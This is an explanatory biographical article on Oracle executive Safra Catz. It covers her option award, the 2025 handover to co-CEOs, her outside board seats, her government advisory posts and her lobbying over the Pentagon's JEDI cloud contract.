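Over the five years, reported pay totals $162 million and the other measure just over $1 billion. The larger figure gives a much better idea of what the award was worth. In fiscal 2025 Catz made $510.9 million by exercising 3.8 million options, but Oracle calculated her pay as 11 times that of its median employee, because the official ratio uses reported pay.

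Catz met four more operating targets after the extension and earned four more blocks of options. At the share price of May 30, 2025, those 10 million options were worth about $1.14 billion more than they cost to exercise. She lost the last two blocks because Oracle did not become the largest seller of online business applications or reach an 80% gross margin on them.

She had to exercise the remaining options by July 20, 2025, when they would expire, but she did not have to sell the shares. Apart from options, she held 1,118,592 shares in both September 2024 and September 2025, which suggests that she kept none of the shares she acquired in between. Some of the proceeds would have gone on tax and the exercise price, which was $639 million for all 12.5 million options. She sold before Oracle's shares jumped to their peak on the September 2025 backlog figure.

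One objection to the extension is that a performance target means less if the board can move the deadline. The committee replied that it had checked Oracle's internal forecasts and found the remaining targets "appropriately challenging," and that shareholders also had to benefit through a higher market value. It also promised that Catz would receive no other share awards during the eight years, and it kept that promise. Oracle's shares rose 130% between the end of fiscal 2022 and the end of fiscal 2025, against 43% for the S&P 500. Still, Catz would have forfeited six of the seven blocks under the original terms, and the extension was worth more to her than everything else Oracle paid her in those years.

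When the committee met large shareholders in fiscal 2025, the shareholders mostly wanted to know what would replace the award. Some favored long performance periods and others favored two or three years, with a mix of awards tied to performance and awards tied to length of service. The board replied that it was still designing the new program and would consider their views.

About 78% of the votes cast in 2024 supported Oracle's executive pay. Oracle (2025) reported 82% support in the November 2025 vote, but Ellison owned about 41% of the company. If he voted all his shares in favor, about 64% of the other votes supported the pay.

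The committee also canceled the fiscal 2025 bonuses, which totaled roughly $12 million, including $5.2 million for Catz, to put the money toward capital spending. The total was about 0.06 percent of that year's capital spending.

### The handover of September 2025

On September 22, 2025, thirteen days after announcing the $455 billion backlog, Catz stepped down as chief executive. Magouyrk and Sicilia succeeded her jointly. In the press release, Catz said that Oracle's technology and business were stronger than ever and that it was the right time to hand over (Oracle, 2025). She told investors on a call that day, "You want to make a transition like this when things are great" (Fortune, 2025).

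The proxy statement, published four days later, describes her as having "retired" from the post under Oracle's succession plan. The press release had not used that word, and she remained an employee. Some evidence suggests the change was planned. Oracle had promoted both successors to president in June, and the board had met Ellison and Catz at least once a year to discuss candidates. But shareholders had been asking for more information about succession, and the board had not given them a date.

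Oracle again had two chief executives, this time with responsibilities divided by product. Magouyrk, then 39, had run cloud infrastructure, and Sicilia, 54, had joined when Oracle bought his employer, Primavera Systems. Both came from the side of the company Catz had never controlled, though Ellison kept overall charge of engineering.

Doug Kehring, the former head of acquisitions, replaced her as principal financial officer on the same day. In April 2026 Hilary Maxson, previously at the electrical equipment company Schneider Electric, became chief financial officer, and Oracle announced that Kehring would leave the financial role. Nobody had held the title of chief financial officer since Catz gave it up in 2014.

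### Executive vice chair

Oracle describes the new job only as helping to oversee the company's strategic direction. The proxy statement lists no department or board committee for her. Jeffrey Henley, her predecessor as finance chief, has been an executive vice chair since 2014. He meets important customers and helps close large deals, which gives a better idea of what the position can involve. Ellison said he and Catz would continue their 26-year partnership, which suggests that her influence still depends more on him than on the title.

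Oracle reported Catz's pay for fiscal 2026 as $10.1 million, close to the $9.5 million Henley received the year before. Gerut (2026) reports in *Oracle gave Larry Ellison and his new co-CEOs nearly $1 billion* that she took her share award as restricted stock, which keeps some value if the price falls. Her successors received options, which pay off only if the shares rise above $308.

Shareholders re-elected Catz to the board on November 18, 2025, with 97% of the votes cast, slightly more than Ellison received. Her new term ran until the next annual meeting, which Oracle's *Annual meeting of stockholders* set for November 18, 2026. Shareholders' mood had changed by then, at least about pay. *Larry Ellisons Aktien sichern Oracle das Ja zur Managervergütung* (Dobler, 2026) reported that Ellison's shares secured approval of Oracle's executive pay.

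### How the contracts have turned out

Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 77% to $18.1 billion in fiscal 2026, almost exactly what Catz had forecast. The backlog grew to $638 billion. Total revenue was $19.3 billion in the quarter reported on September 10, 2026, according to *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Announces Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.18 EPS* (Bannon, 2026). That was about 30% more than a year earlier. To meet its fiscal 2027 target, which it raised to $90 billion in March 2026, Oracle needs to average about $23.6 billion in each of the remaining three quarters.

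Capital spending for fiscal 2026 was much higher than Catz had predicted. On her last results call she put it at about $35 billion, and it came to $55.7 billion. Further contracts signed by her successors caused some of the increase, but the spending was always going to come before the revenue. Oracle spent $23.7 billion more on capital projects that year than it generated in cash from operations. It sold $43 billion of bonds, and in the summer of 2026 it raised another $20 billion by selling about 142 million new shares at $141 each. Catz had previously overseen the buyback of 2.2 billion shares over a decade.

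Oracle was also cutting jobs. In September 2025, the month of the handover, it disclosed a restructuring plan that would cost up to $1.6 billion, mostly in severance.

Oracle's share price began to fall soon after the handover. The options that Magouyrk and Sicilia received in September 2025 were priced at $308, and by the end of fiscal 2026 the shares had dropped to about $226. Shareholders still had a 38% return for that fiscal year, as Gerut notes, because the shares had started the year at about $166. By September 25, 2026, they had fallen to $137, less than half their price a year earlier. That week Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside a company's control, over a data center in New Mexico, and the cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record.

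## Company boards, the Trump transition and government advisory posts

### Seats on other companies' boards

Catz has sat on the boards of three other large companies as an outside director, meaning one who is not also an executive of the company. Outside directors help choose the chief executive, set executives' pay, review the accounts and vote on large acquisitions. They meet several times a year and decide as a group, so a company's results can rarely be traced to one of them.

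Catz's first outside board seat was at HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, from 2008 through 2015, according to a speaker biography on Stanford Law School's conference site. She joined while she was Oracle's president and, until September 2008, also its chief financial officer. Disney elected her to its board in December 2017, and she started the following February. Disney added another technology executive, Francis deSouza, at the same time, while it was preparing to sell films and television directly to viewers online.

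She left Disney's board in July 2024, apparently because the Ellison family was due to take control of a competitor. Gerut (2024), in *Oracle CEO Safra Catz steps down from Disney’s board*, connects her departure with a $28 billion deal between Paramount, the film and television group, and Skydance, a studio founded by Larry Ellison's son David. Once the deal closed, Disney's directors could hardly discuss strategy freely in front of someone who worked for Larry Ellison. The Clayton Act also generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, so she could not easily have kept her Disney seat and later taken one at Paramount.

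The deal closed in August 2025, and Catz joined the board of the merged company, Paramount Skydance. She owes this seat directly to the Ellison family. According to Paramount Skydance's *Form 8-K* (2026), a company called Harbor Lights owns all the voting shares, and the Ellisons control Harbor Lights through companies that David Ellison manages. Before the annual meeting in July 2026, Harbor Lights planned to elect all ten directors, including Catz, by written consent. Other shareholders could watch the webcast and submit up to two questions each. At Oracle, ordinary shareholders do vote on her seat, though Larry Ellison's stake gives him by far the most votes.

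When Skydance named Paramount's new board in 2025, it labeled three directors independent, Barbara Byrne, Justin Hamill and Sherry Lansing, but not Catz, according to the list in National Law Review's *Skydance Media Announces Full Slate of Board Designees for Paramount*. Catz sits on the compensation committee with Hamill and Gerald Cardinale, an investor who chairs it. Such committees normally set the pay of senior executives, and Paramount's most senior executive is the son of Catz's boss. Stock exchanges usually require compensation committee members to be independent but exempt companies with a controlling shareholder.

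Catz was still on the board in October 2026, after Paramount had merged with Warner Bros. Discovery and taken the name Skydance. Skydance (2026) announced that all of Paramount's directors would stay on, and *Skydance Adds Laurene Powell Jobs and Bobby Kotick to Board of Directors* (Manfredi, 2026) lists Catz among them. She is also a defendant in a Delaware lawsuit that a shareholder brought on the company's behalf (Robbins, 2026, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*). The suit names Larry Ellison and all ten directors elected that summer, so her inclusion reveals little about her own conduct.

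Oracle's biography of Catz lists her as a trustee of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in young companies whose technology could be useful to US intelligence agencies. Trustees oversee the organization, while its staff find and manage the investments. She also lectures on accounting at Stanford's Graduate School of Business.

### The 2016 transition

Catz favored Marco Rubio, a Florida senator, over Donald Trump in the 2016 Republican primaries and donated to Rubio's campaign. Ellison also supported Rubio.

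Trump invited the heads of large technology companies to a meeting in New York on December 14, 2016, five weeks after he won the election. Many people in the industry had opposed him, and most of those attending said little in public beforehand. But Catz said in a statement that she planned to tell Trump "we are with him and will help in any way we can," and that the industry would be stronger if he reformed the tax code, reduced regulation and negotiated better trade deals. Oracle had a particular interest in tax reform because it kept most of its cash abroad and would have owed US tax if it brought the money home.

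The next day Catz joined the executive committee of Trump's transition team, the group that prepares a president-elect's administration to take office. She remained joint chief executive of Oracle. The committee advised Trump on whom to appoint and what to do first. Its members included Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who had backed Trump during the campaign, and Devin Nunes, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee.

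She had little time to influence the new government. Trump had already chosen most of his cabinet when she joined, and he took office on January 20. But the appointment gave her a working relationship with his advisers, and both Thiel and Nunes figure in her later political activity.

Some of Oracle's staff objected. George Polisner, an executive who had been at the company since the 1990s, resigned in a public letter a few days after the announcement. Echoing her statement, he wrote that he was not with the president-elect and would not help him. The letter attracted press coverage because a senior employee was criticizing his own chief executive by name, but one resignation does not show what most of Oracle's more than 130,000 employees thought.

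### Government jobs she did not take

News organizations reported several times that Trump might give Catz a full-time job. During the transition, they mentioned her as a possible US trade representative or director of national intelligence. Bloomberg News reported in April 2017 that Trump's team had talked to her about joining the administration. A report in March 2018 named her among the candidates to succeed H. R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser.

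Catz's place on the transition team was public, but all of these reports relied on unnamed sources. The timing of the first two is plausible, since both posts were still open when she joined the transition. Trump gave them to Robert Lighthizer, a trade lawyer, and Dan Coats, a former senator. The 2018 report is harder to assess. Catz had no background in diplomacy or the military, and Trump chose John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations. None of the reports establishes that Trump offered her a job or that she turned one down.

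Taking any of these posts would have meant leaving Oracle and probably selling or restricting her Oracle shares. In July 2017 Oracle gave her a strong financial reason to stay, the option award that eventually earned her more than $1 billion.

Her donations after 2016 went mainly to Republicans. She gave more than $150,000 to Republican candidates and groups for the 2018 elections, including money for Nunes. She and her husband later contributed $250,000 toward Trump's 2020 campaign.

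### Three advisory bodies

Catz was one of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 to work out what the United States should do about AI in defense and intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in a world shaped by AI. It recommended that the government double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and that the armed forces be ready to use AI by 2025.

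The members presented the recommendations jointly, so Catz's own contribution is hard to identify. The commission's makeup was a more general problem, because its members also included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. Their companies, like Oracle, sold the computing power that the government would need to follow the advice. A group with these members would predictably favor spending more on the technology. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and a commission without such people would have known less about the subject.

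In March 2022 Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's secretary of homeland security, appointed Catz to the Homeland Security Advisory Council, which advises the secretary on issues such as border security and cyberattacks. She had helped fund Trump's campaign against Biden less than two years earlier, which suggests that her government posts were not simply rewards for her donations.

Trump appointed Catz to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) on March 25, 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). PCAST is a group of unpaid outside experts who advise the White House on science and technology policy. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists 13 initial members, including two from Oracle, Catz and Larry Ellison. The White House said it would appoint more members and could go up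 to 24.

Taylor describes the choice of members as a striking departure. Trump's first-term council had 15 members, including eight university scientists and only two chief executives. In 2026 almost all the initial members were current or former heads of technology companies, and the only university scientist was the physicist John Martinis. Earlier administrations also recruited from industry, but they usually picked heads of research or chief technology officers. Catz, a banker by training who never ran Oracle's engineering, would have been an unusual choice for any previous council.

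On October 15, the White House's AI task force commissioned a report from PCAST on the risks of AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report was to cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity, technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of AI models. The task force had 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI.

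Three weeks later the administration canceled a meeting of a White House technology panel that included the heads of Nvidia and Meta (Sunil, 2026, *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*). The panel was almost certainly PCAST, since both men are members.

The assignment puts Catz closer to a conflict of interest than her earlier advisory posts did. Oracle's growth now depends on renting computing power to AI developers, and strict recommendations on AI models could reduce those customers' demand for it. She also holds many Oracle shares. Several other members have similar interests, so the council cannot solve the problem by having one member step aside.

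### The Pentagon cloud contract

The best-known complaint about Catz's access to government concerns JEDI, a Defense Department cloud computing contract that could last ten years and be worth up to $10 billion. The department planned to give the whole contract to one supplier. Amazon, the largest cloud company, was the favorite, and Oracle was among its competitors.

On April 3, 2018, Catz had dinner with Trump at the White House as a guest of Thiel, whom Trump had invited. Fortune's *Oracle’s CEO Might Have Given Trump Another Reason to Slam Amazon* (2018), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, says she complained that the department seemed to have designed the competition for Amazon to win. She did not emphasize that Oracle was competing too. Trump said he wanted the process to be fair, but gave no sign that he would intervene. His press secretary said afterwards that he was not involved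 in the process.

On April 16, during a visit to Israel, Catz confirmed to reporters that she had told Trump about her reservations over the Pentagon's one-cloud plan (Kahan, 2018, *Commenting on Pentagon Contract Oracle’s Safra Catz Blasts “One Cloud” Plan*). BloombergQuint's *Oracle CEO Tells Trump Pentagon Cloud Plan Makes 'No Sense'* quotes her as challenging anyone to name a significant commercial customer that used only one cloud. Data Center Knowledge's *Oracle Co-CEO Tells Trump Pentagon Cloud Plan Makes No Sense* reports that she usually kept a lower profile than Hurd, except on Oracle's affairs in Washington.

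The department still kept to its plan for a single supplier. Oracle sued the government, alleging that it had illegally favored Amazon (Los Angeles Times, *Larry Ellison joins Peter Thiel in Trump’s camp*, 2020). In April 2019 the department eliminated Oracle, leaving Amazon and Microsoft as the finalists. That summer the White House told the department to re-examine the contract, and in October the department awarded it to Microsoft. According to Axios' *In the Trump era, Oracle holds tech sway* (2019), Oracle had a better relationship with Microsoft than with Amazon and preferred that Microsoft win.

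Amazon also went to court and partly blamed Catz. In a filing quoted by Business Insider, Amazon said Trump's criticism of its bid was "emboldened by allies who were Amazon's competitors." It said Trump's discussions with Catz and his advisers had "culminated" in a summer 2018 order to Defense Secretary James Mattis to "screw Amazon" out of the contract. The story of the order came from a memoir by Guy Snodgrass, Mattis's former speechwriter, who also wrote that Mattis refused to carry it out.

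The chronology weakens Amazon's account. Trump had started a series of public attacks on Amazon on March 29, five days before the dinner, and had been hostile to its founder, Jeff Bezos, for much longer, so he didn't need Catz to turn him against the company. She could, however, give him a specific contract to be angry about and a respectable reason to object to it. He had not mentioned JEDI in public at that point, but he may well have heard about it from others, because Microsoft, IBM and members of Congress were making the same complaint.

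The Defense Department's inspector general looked into the award and in 2020 found no evidence that superiors had pressured the officials who chose Microsoft. The finding was incomplete because the White House claimed a legal privilege that limited what witnesses could say about their conversations with the White House.

Catz's argument about the contract was also reasonable in itself. In 2019 a federal judge found a flaw in the department's legal justification for using a single supplier. Oracle still lost its case because its bid did not meet another of the department's requirements and would have been excluded anyway.

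Catz held no government post at the time of the dinner. Her work on the transition had ended more than a year earlier, and Congress had not yet created the AI commission. She was lobbying the president as a business executive, which is legal, and the conflict-of-interest rules for officials did not apply to her. Still, most bidders cannot make their case to the president over dinner. She had this access because of Thiel, who had served with her on the transition team, and she used it on a matter in which Oracle stood to gain.

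The Defense Department canceled JEDI in July 2021, while Amazon's lawsuit was still pending. In December 2022 it replaced the contract with one worth up to $9 billion and divided the work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.
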